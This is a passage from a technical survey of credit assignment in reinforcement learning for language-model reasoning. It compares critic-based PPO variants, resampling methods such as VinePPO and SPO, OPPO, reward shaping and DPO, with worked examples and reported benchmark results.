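Schulman and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for simulated robots, while λ = 0 led to "excessive bias and poor performance". The robots learning to walk received a reward at every time step, so even a span of 20 steps contained a lot of real feedback. A model that answers a mathematics problem gets no reward until the end, so over a span of 20 tokens in the middle of the answer, its only feedback is the critic's predictions.

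### How accurate are real critics?

Zhang notes that researchers still debate the quality of PPO's token-level baselines. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, after an extensive search for good settings. They compared the critic's prediction at each reasoning step with an estimate of the true value, which they obtained by having the model finish the answer 256 times from that point and averaging the scores.

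The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of this average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. It often mistook hopeless prefixes for promising ones, and vice versa. The researchers' own method, which averages a few fresh continuations, was correct 70% to 90% of the time.

These high percentages probably come mainly from prefixes where the outcome is nearly settled and the true value is close to 0 or 1. The method averages nine continuations by default, so its estimates are multiples of 1/9. When the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.444 and 0.556, which both miss by more than 0.05.

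A second test more closely measures what credit assignment requires. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Near ties among the five steps can't fully explain this failure, because the method based on fresh continuations consistently found the best step with high accuracy. Near ties may still have contributed, since most steps in these answers hardly changed the chance of success.

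The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where prediction should be easier because less of the answer is left to generate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorized the openings of familiar solutions and generalized poorly to the more varied text that followed.

Explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, did not reveal any of this. It is the share of the variation in scores that the critic's predictions account for. Here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which the paper takes as a sign of a well-trained critic. A critic can reach that level just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Predicting 0.95 or 0.05 from the prompt alone explains 81% of the variance, but gives every possible next step within a problem the same value.

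### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on difficult mathematics. As is common, they started the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of the AIME 2024 problems.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions rise as the answer gets longer, so each token appears to improve the answer. GAE adds up these false improvements, and the earliest tokens get the largest total. The measured advantages showed this pattern, and the researchers conclude that the bias towards early tokens made the answers shorter.

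That explanation seems to leave out a step. If every possible next token got the same bonus, the bonus would cancel on average, just as a baseline does. The bias shortens answers only if it favors tokens that bring the end closer, and a critic whose predictions are too low can produce such a bias. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct whether the model concludes now or after 100 more tokens, but the critic predicts 0.2 at every prefix. Concluding now gets an average weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. At λ = 0.95, continuing gets only 0.3 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.002. Training would teach the model to stop early, although stopping early has no benefit. A critic whose predictions are too high would have the opposite effect.

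Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, together called VC-PPO. The first is to train the critic before the policy. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the final scores until its error is low. The error fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, which the researchers interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. After the same amount of subsequent reinforcement learning, AIME scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of critic training, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfits if this phase lasts too long.

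The second remedy is to use different values of λ for the critic and the policy. Many implementations train the critic on a target that contains its own later predictions:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t} R(y)$$

At λ = 0.95, the critic's target for a prefix 1,000 tokens from the end effectively depends only on its predictions at nearby prefixes, which may be wrong, whereas at λ = 1 the target is the final score. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference, but those robots were not trained on one reward given after thousands of steps.

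VC-PPO therefore uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the results on AIME were:

| Method | Policy's λ | Problems solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, no critic | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.99 is not meaningful. The drop at λ = 1 is more informative. At that setting, the critic removes luck before each token but not after it, and the method did worse than GRPO, which has no critic, so the benefit in this experiment seems to have come from bootstrapping. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8, compared with 38.9 for GRPO.

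Yuan and colleagues also report that a version "without" the second remedy scored 29.4. Its results on AIME and on GPQA, a set of science questions, exactly match those of the version with λ = 1 for the policy, so both networks seem to have used λ = 1 in that test. If so, the comparison shows the harm from noisy weights for the policy, not the harm from training the critic on its own predictions.

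### Adapting λ to the length of the answer

A later paper from the same company provides the missing comparison. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep both remedies and let the policy's λ depend on the length l of each answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The weights λ^l in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which gives a rough idea of how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. For a fixed λ of 0.95, this span is 20 tokens. The new formula makes it 5% of the answer:

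| Length of answer | λ | Approximate span in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

The first token still depends almost entirely on the critic, because the last change has a weight of only about two billionths in its estimate, whether the answer is 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long. The adaptation mostly makes the estimate less sensitive to errors at individual nearby prefixes, by spreading the weight over more of them.

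Setting λ by answer length also weakens the guarantee that GAE is right on average when the critic is perfect. That guarantee holds because later one-step advantages average zero, but it requires a λ that doesn't depend on how the answer turns out. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the formula gives their negative later advantages more weight than the positive later advantages of short, correct answers, and the two no longer cancel. *VAPO* doesn't measure the size of this effect. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists adaptive advantage estimation and the critic's accuracy among the method's possible weaknesses, and calls for a rule with a theoretical basis.

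The researchers removed one component at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without prior critic training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the looser upper clipping limit | 46 |
| DAPO, a refined method without a critic | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Training the critic first had the largest effect, followed by separating the two values of λ. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so these drops are probably not due to chance in a single run. But the comparison with DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's effect. For example, VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and without this component it scored 54, which is 4 points above DAPO, or little more than one AIME problem.

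*VAPO* also mentions that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used a critic with full returns instead of GAE, did only about as well as methods without a critic. This fits the poor result for λ = 1 in VC-PPO.

### Why critics remain inaccurate

A rollout of 10,000 tokens gives a critic 10,000 training examples, all with the same target. If a wrong answer contains 9,000 tokens of sound reasoning, the critic is trained to predict 0 even for the sound prefixes. Only other rollouts can correct this, and long prefixes almost never occur twice, so the critic has to assign similar values to different texts that are equally promising. That may require almost as much mathematical skill as solving the problem.

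The differences the critic has to detect are also small. Suppose two possible next steps lead to success 51% and 49% of the time. It would take about 5,000 continuations from each step for the difference to be twice its standard error. The critic usually gets at most one from each, and its loss barely penalizes missing the difference. Predicting 0.5 for both steps increases the average squared error by only 0.0001, on top of about 0.25 that no critic can avoid. But if the critic does predict 0.5 for both, a policy trained with λ = 0 learns nothing about which step is better.

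The loss measures how close each prediction is to the score, but the policy depends on differences between predictions at neighboring prefixes. Schulman and colleagues raised this issue in 2015, when they asked how errors in the value function relate to errors in the policy gradient, and suggested that an answer could lead to a better measure of error for training critics. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a related difficulty in reinforcement learning generally. As tasks become more complex, each action affects less of the outcome, and it becomes harder to learn values that rank the actions correctly.

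Finally, the right predictions change as the policy improves. In the earlier example, a model that has just begun to use the good method succeeds 10% of the time with it and 20% with the bad one. Suppose the critic has learned these values. If the model picks both methods equally often, the prediction before the choice is 0.15, and G gets 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 at λ = 0. If other problems then teach the model to complete G correctly 80% of the time, an outdated critic would still give G −0.05 at λ = 0, whereas the credit at λ = 1 would reflect the new success rate immediately. VAPO sets the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's so that the critic can keep up. The higher rate helps only if the new rollouts contain enough information to update the predictions.

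### Value estimates without a trained critic

Yang and colleagues found little bootstrapping in current methods, but they note that some researchers see advantages in critics for long tasks. One recent proposal still assigns a value to every prefix but obtains it from a different source.

OPPO, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the known correct answer to a problem to estimate how promising an unfinished solution is. It starts from the odds of success, V/(1 − V), and multiplies them at each token by

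$$\kappa_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

This is Bayes' rule. In the three-token example, 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones contain G, so κ is 4. Choosing G raises the odds from 1 to 4, which corresponds to a value of 0.8. B lowers them to 1/4, or a value of 0.2. "Sure" is equally common in correct and wrong answers, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

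For a real model, OPPO has to approximate both probabilities. It uses the token's probability given the correct answer as the numerator and the token's probability without that hint as the denominator. This needs only one extra pass over the text, by either the policy or a stronger model, and no training on final scores.

The substitute for the denominator gives advantages that have the right sign but are too small in magnitude. Even if the hint gives exactly the right probability for G among correct answers, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 instead of 4, so the estimated value after G is 0.62 instead of 0.8. After B, it is 0.29 instead of 0.2.

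Li and colleagues report that the estimated values were well calibrated against actual success rates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through an answer. Like explained variance, calibration doesn't test whether the estimates can rank possible next steps. The researchers also checked whether the advantages in each answer add up to the final score minus the starting value, as they should. On 200 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, the discrepancy grew with the length of the answer and was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones.

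Before training, OPPO gives every token's advantage the sign of the final outcome, so that the verifier alone, rather than these estimates, determines which answers to reinforce. In the rollout with "Sure", B and a correct last step, the value estimate would correctly fall after B, but training would still make B more likely.

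## Can credit be measured by resampling, or the score divided among tokens?

A trainer can measure the value of a prefix without a critic by having the model finish the answer several times from that point and averaging the scores. An accurate average can require thousands of completions. Dividing the existing score among the tokens takes much less compute, but the quality of the result depends on the rule for dividing it.

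### Fresh continuations from the same prefix

Kazemnejad and colleagues designed VinePPO to replace the critic whose errors they had measured. It keeps the rest of PPO and estimates the value of a prefix as

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R\big(y^{(k)}\big)$$

where the y^(k) are K answers that the current policy completes from prefix s_t. The credit for a piece of text is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. To save computation, VinePPO makes this comparison once per reasoning step and gives every token in the step the same credit. It then discards the extra continuations.

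Zhang describes VinePPO's credit differently, as the final score minus the estimated value before the token. That version would include all the luck that comes after the token, which the formula in the VinePPO paper removes.

The estimate is right on average for any K, but it is noisy. If the true value is v, the estimate's variance is v(1 − v)/K. At v = 0.5 and the default K = 9, the standard error is √(0.25/9), or about 0.17. Credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24. Nine continuations are therefore usually too few to tell whether a step helped or hurt, because most steps barely change the value. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 5,000 continuations from each branch.

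Training can tolerate much of this noise because the errors average out over many updates. For the three-token example, with independent estimates at each prefix, the variance of the push is:

| Weight | Variance on method | Variance on opener |
|---|---|---|
| Final score − 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Resampling, K = 1 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Resampling, K = 3 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Resampling, K = 9 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

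Sampling one continuation per prefix is worse than subtracting the average score, while sampling nine removes more than 70% of the remaining variance. But nine continuations from each of three prefixes contain as many tokens as 18 complete answers, and averaging over 18 additional ordinary rollouts would reduce the variance on the method token further, to about 0.002.

Resampling does better when the outcome is nearly settled. If the chance of success is 0.99 both before and after a token, nearly all continuations succeed and the token gets almost no credit, as it should. A continuation also takes less compute than a training rollout of the same length, because the model only generates it and doesn't train on it.

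Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on MATH and on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time on the larger model and one third on the smaller. Increasing K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and shortened the time to reach a given accuracy. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO did better on new problems than the other methods.

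### Sharing the cost among branches

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of prefixes that need continuations by dividing an answer into segments and estimating the value only at the boundaries. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, places the boundaries by counting tokens whose probability falls below a threshold. A token with probability p can change the value by at most 1 − p, because the value before it is an average in which that token already has weight p. A long run of near-certain tokens therefore rarely needs a measurement in the middle.

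In the main experiment, each segment contained five low-probability tokens, and the trainer sampled nine continuations at each boundary. SPO-chain also applied a mask that limits the update to the low-probability tokens. The researchers trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model RhoMath on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO with the mask | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain without the mask | 55.0 |
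| SPO-chain | 56.7 |

SPO-chain beat GRPO by 11 points, but adding the mask to GRPO raised its score by 7.9 points without resampling. When both methods used the mask, segment credit added 3.1 points. Shorter segments, with two low-probability tokens each, did only slightly better than the default, and segments with 100 such tokens did much worse.

The researchers suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and reduces overfitting. The mask also changes the average update. Suppose the model has two options with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.9. Training then skips this choice whenever the model picks the common option, so a constant weight w no longer cancels and adds 0.05 × 0.95 × w to the push towards the rare option. Under broadcast credit, the average weight is positive after a promising prefix, so the mask makes rare options more likely there even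 if they don't help. The experiment doesn't show how much of GRPO's improvement comes from this side effect.

For long answers, Guo and colleagues considered VinePPO too slow to include in their comparison, and arranged the samples in a tree instead. The model writes six openings of fixed length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete answers. The value of a segment is the average of its children's values, and its credit is that value minus its siblings' average. The model also trains on every segment.

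The estimates become less precise towards the end of the answer. The value after a first segment averages 36 final scores, the value after a second averages six, and a last segment has only its own score. The last layer is therefore GRPO with groups of six answers that start from a shared partial solution. If each answer has 300 tokens and the first two segments have 30 each, sharing openings saves only about 18% of the text, because the tree needs 53,100 tokens and 216 separate answers would need 64,800.

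Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with answers limited to about 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. They tested it on 500 MATH problems under three limits:

| Token limit in the test | Starting model (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO-tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With a large token budget, the tree method's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8. The method mainly trained the model to reach correct answers in fewer tokens, and hardly increased the number of problems it could solve.

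Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use no extra samples at all. Their method, TEMPO, relies on the fact that some answers in an ordinary GRPO group begin the same way. It estimates the value of a prefix as the average score of the answers that share it, and adds the change in this value to GRPO's weight:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\sigma}$$

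The estimated value changes only where answers diverge, so the correction is zero at all other tokens. After an answer has diverged from the rest of its group, its estimated value is its own final score, and every later token gets ordinary GRPO credit.

In the earlier group of four answers, three use the good method (G) and score 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth uses the bad method and scores 0. If all four begin with "Sure", the estimated value is 1/2 before the method and 2/3 after G, so TEMPO's weights on G are 4/3, 4/3 and −2/3, for a total of 2. GRPO's weights of 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. TEMPO always doubles GRPO's total at the first fork because, as Sullivan and Koller proved, GRPO already compares shared prefixes. The correction increases the weight at that fork but adds no new information about which branch is better.

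That emphasis may still help. Tran and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with TEMPO. It scored 91.0% on MATH, compared with 87.6% for GRPO, and 79.2% on MedQA's medical exam questions, compared with 76.1%. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, TEMPO's gain on MATH was 4.6 points in the main comparison but only about 0.5 to 2 points in a separate test with different group sizes. Tran and colleagues don't explain the difference.

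### Does re-feeding the text restore the model's state?

VinePPO assumes that a trainer can return a model to any point in an answer by feeding it the text up to that point. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measures the error this assumption introduces. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each token. If the software has to recompute those results from the text, it groups the calculations differently, so some numbers round differently and the token probabilities shift slightly. Occasionally the sampler then draws a different token, and the rest of the continuation can change completely.

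Matteson had models write eight answers to each GSM8K problem and selected tokens where the two most likely options had similar probabilities. For each such token, the model wrote K continuations after the token it had chosen and K after the runner-up. The token's credit was the difference between the two average scores. Matteson computed this credit in three passes with identical random seeds:

1. The software continued from the stored results of the original answer.
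2. It repeated the first pass without deliberate changes, which gave a "replica floor" for the noise in the measurement itself.
3. It cleared the stored results and re-fed the text.

The table shows how often the credit changed between positive, zero and negative relative to the first pass. It excludes tokens with zero credit in all three passes.

| Model and setting | Re-fed text (%) | Replica floor (%) |
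|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 35.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most likely token each time, K = 1 | 40.2 | 13.8 |
| A GRPO-trained 7B model, K = 4 | 35.4 | 9.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4, consistent rounding | 0 | 0 |

The two nominally identical passes disagreed on 9% to 23% of the tokens, and re-feeding the text changed the credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than this replica floor. When only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass are counted, the excess is 7 to 21 points. The runs in the last row used software routines whose rounding doesn't depend on how calculations are grouped, and all three passes matched exactly. This confirms that rounding caused the disagreement, at least in the one configuration where Matteson tried these routines.

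Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value. Credit switched directly between positive and negative for at most 6.2% of tokens with re-fed text and 5.9% in the replica. The average credit in the main setting shifted by −0.011, within the margin of error.

Using identical seeds removed most of the ordinary sampling noise from these numbers. If both options lead to success half the time and K is 4, two estimates with fresh seeds would differ in sign about 66% of the time, far more often than re-feeding changed the sign. VinePPO draws fresh continuations anyway, so small rounding differences that favor neither option should do little harm to its average update.

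The noise is a bigger problem for researchers trying to identify the decisive tokens in one answer. Matteson selected all tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value. The overlap between the sets from the first and third passes, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both sets, ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. For the first and second passes, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.96.

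The study covers one problem set, one type of graphics processor and one version of the serving software. It includes only one pass with re-fed text, so the noise within that procedure is unknown. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states and discloses this conflict of interest, but recommends another group's rounding fix as the first choice.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

A trainer can also reward individual tokens during an answer, but the model may then learn to collect those rewards instead of earning a good final score. For example, if every "Wait" earned 0.1, the model could increase its reward by repeating the word.

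Potential-based shaping avoids this. The trainer assigns each prefix a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each token. Without discounting, the additions over a whole answer sum to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

if every finished answer has a potential of 0. All answers to the prompt therefore lose the same amount, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A prefix that contains "Wait" could have a potential 0.1 higher than one that doesn't, but the model would have to pay back the 0.1 by the end of the answer.

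The same cancellation limits what shaping can achieve. If a token receives its full reward-to-go, the later potentials cancel, leaving R(y) − Φ(s_t). The potential then acts as a baseline, like a critic at λ = 1, and removes none of the noise from sampling later tokens. A lower λ would reduce that noise, but the guarantee would no longer apply, and an inaccurate potential could push the policy in the wrong direction.

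### Dividing the score by prediction or attention

RUDDER, a method from 2019 that predates its use with language models, divides the score using predictions. As Zhang describes it, a sequence model learns to predict the final return from each partial sequence, and the credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(y_1, \dots, y_t) - \hat R(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

With perfect predictions, this is the one-step advantage. RUDDER therefore needs the same information as a critic at λ = 0 and has the same problem of learning it accurately.

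RED applies a similar idea to reward models. According to Zhang, it uses an existing reward model to estimate how much each token contributes to the score, without additional reinforcement learning. This takes little compute, but the estimates may be less reliable because the reward model is weak on unfinished answers.

Attention-based credit (ABC) uses a different part of the reward model. When the model computes its score, it combines information from all the tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to that combination. ABC gives token t a share of the score in proportion to its attention weight α_t:

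$$r_t = \alpha_t R(y), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = 1$$

The shares add up to the original score, so the total reward for an answer doesn't change. But a potential may depend only on the prefix, whereas these weights and the score depend on the finished answer. As a result, training with reward-to-go can favor the worse token. Suppose one choice of last token leads to a score of 1 and has an attention weight of 0.1, while another leads to a score of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.9. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.45, so the worse token gets the higher reward. Reward-to-go leaves out the rest of each score because it was assigned to earlier tokens, even though the last token affected it.

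Any weights that sum to 1 produce shares that add up to the right total, so a correct total isn't evidence that the division is right. Attention shows where the reward model gets the information for its score. The model might attend mainly to the final number in a mathematical answer, since that number reveals whether the answer is correct, and barely attend to the choice of method that produced it.

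A change in prediction can also misrepresent a token's effect. In the earlier example, "Wait" raises the chance of success after both sound and faulty drafts, but the model writes it mostly after mistakes. A predictor that doesn't detect the mistake would forecast success with probability 0.59 before "Wait" and 0.47 after it. "Wait" would then get a credit of −0.12, even though it helps, because it reveals a mistake that already existed. Only a predictor that takes full account of the draft would give "Wait" positive credit.

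### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In SCAR, as Zhang describes it, the members are segments of an answer. A segment's credit is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the segments could join. The credits add up to the total score, equal contributors get equal credit, and a segment that never adds anything gets none. With n segments there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so SCAR estimates the average from a sample.

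The result depends on what it means for a segment to be absent. One option is to fix the tokens that are present and let the policy redraw the others. For an answer made up of "Sure", G and a correct last step, the average score is then 0.5 with nothing fixed, 0.8 with G fixed, and 1 whenever the correct last step is fixed. G therefore adds 0.3 if it is fixed before the last step and nothing if it is fixed afterwards.

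| Token | One-step advantage | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Correct last step | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Both columns add up to 0.5, but the Shapley credit for G is only half its advantage. The same is true when the last step is wrong, and for B, whose Shapley credit is −0.15. A trainer that used these credits as weights would halve the average push on the method token. Half of the Shapley average comes from an order in which the last step is fixed before the model chooses its method, which never happens when the model writes an answer. The fairness conditions are a sensible way to divide a result, but they don't make the shares a correct policy gradient.

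### Scoring the reasoning steps

Zhang also treats process reward models as a way to assign credit step by step. One such system, Math-Shepherd, generates its training labels by resampling. It samples several continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough reach the right answer. A network trained on these labels can score new steps without further sampling. But the labels depend on how well the model that wrote the continuations could finish from that step, so they may become outdated when the policy improves.

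How a trainer combines the scores matters as much as their accuracy. If it adds them up, the model can earn more by writing more steps. PURE, a method that Zhang discusses, judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} r_k\Big], \qquad V_{\text{min}}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{k \ge t} r_k\Big]$$

Here r_k is the score of step k. Suppose one solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has three steps that score 0.6 each:

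| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One bad step among good ones | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Three fair steps | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| First solution with five more steps that score 0.9 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

With the sum, the solution with the bad step scores higher, and padding widens the gap. Using the minimum prevents both, and it suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. According to Zhang, PURE's analysis finds that using the minimum reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

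Using the minimum lets a single step that the scorer wrongly marks down determine the value of the whole solution. A model could also write one vague step that scores 0.9 and beat every solution in the table, so the trainer still needs to check the final answer. If the scores estimate the chance of success, rewarding the change in score at each step also removes the incentive to pad, because the intermediate scores cancel when the changes are added up, as in potential-based shaping.

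### Scoring tokens with the known answer

OPPO, the method that Li and colleagues proposed, needs no extra continuations either. At each token, it multiplies the odds of success by κ_t, the ratio of the token's probability among successful answers to that among failed ones. In log-odds, ℓ = log(V/(1 − V)), the multiplication becomes a sum:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + \log \kappa_t$$

Each token adds its own evidence, and the logistic function σ turns the running total back into a value. The token's credit is the change in that value:

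$$A_t = \sigma(\ell_t + \log \kappa_t) - \sigma(\ell_t) \approx V_t(1 - V_t)\log \kappa_t$$

The approximation holds when κ_t is near 1. Even for G, where κ is 4, it gives 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35, close to the exact 0.3. The factor V(1 − V) is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes settled. A token can therefore be strong evidence of the known answer and still get little credit, if success or failure was already nearly certain before it.

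The weak point is the denominator of κ, for which OPPO substitutes the token's ordinary probability, computed without the known answer as a hint. By Bayes' rule, the ratio to the ordinary probability is exactly V_{t+1}/V_t, the factor by which the token changes the chance of success. OPPO multiplies the odds by this factor instead of the value itself, which makes the credit too small by a factor of about 1 − V when changes are small. The following table shows the effect for a mistake that halves the chance of success, assuming that the hint gives exactly the right probabilities:

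| Value before the mistake | True credit | OPPO's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The estimate is nearly right in answers that were already failing, but it misses most of the damage when a promising answer goes wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution works best at low values and say the gap is largest near 0.5, but the share of credit lost keeps growing as the value rises further. Multiplying the value directly would avoid the substitution, but an imperfect hint could then push the estimated value above 1, which can't happen with log-odds.

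The errors also accumulate. With exact hint probabilities, a correct answer that starts at a value of 0.5 would end at 0.67 instead of 1. Li and colleagues report that their credits miss the correct total by only 0.007 on average, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared several versions, with these results in percent:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
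|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| OPPO, model scores its own tokens | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| OPPO, 32-billion-parameter model scores them | 77.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| OPPO with own scores, no V(1 − V) factor | 74.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| OPPO with own scores, no sign rule | 71.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

The paper's largest gain for this model, 6 points on the AMC mathematics competition, depends on the larger scoring model, and some of it may come from that model's greater skill. The gain of 4.5 points with the model's own scores is a cleaner test of the credit rule. The AIME results warrant more caution because another table in the paper reports scores of 26.7 for GRPO and 31.7 for OPPO on what appears to be the same model.

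The gains were largest for long answers. On MATH-500, OPPO scored 62.8% on answers longer than 1,024 tokens, compared with GRPO's 52.0%, but was only 0.7 points ahead on answers of up to 256 tokens. But training can change the length of a model's answers, so each length group may contain different test questions for the two methods.

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing the rule that gives every token the sign of the final outcome. With perfect value estimates, the rule would do harm by reducing the average push towards G from 0.15 to 0.09. In practice, however, without the rule OPPO did worse than GRPO. Li and colleagues found that tokens related to the known answer could get positive credit even in flawed solutions. The hint seems more useful for estimating how much a token matters than for deciding whether it helped.

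## How do preference pairs assign credit to tokens?

A preference pair records which of two answers someone preferred, with no score for either. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this comparison to push the probabilities of the preferred answer's tokens up and those of the rejected answer's tokens down. It gives equal weight to every token after the first difference between the answers and no weight to the opening tokens they share.

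### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of a high score minus a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy for this goal has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their scores. The constant therefore cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

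$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and ρ_θ(y) is an answer's log-ratio, log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss, in the direction

$$-\nabla L = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[c\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

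The factor c lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Each pair has only one factor, so it is the same for every token in the pair.

To see what each token receives, let m be the first position at which the answers differ. Before m, both answers have the same token after the same prefix, so the gradients are identical and cancel:

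$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{t \ge m} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) - \sum_{t \ge m} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})$$

From m onwards nothing cancels exactly, even if the answers later use the same words, because those words now follow different prefixes.

The table shows the effect on two pairs from the three-token example. Each choice has its own parameter, and the pushes are in units of βc.

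| Pair | Push towards "Sure" | Push towards G | Push towards a correct step after G | Push towards a correct step after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", G, correct over "Sure", G, wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sure", G, correct over "Well", B, wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

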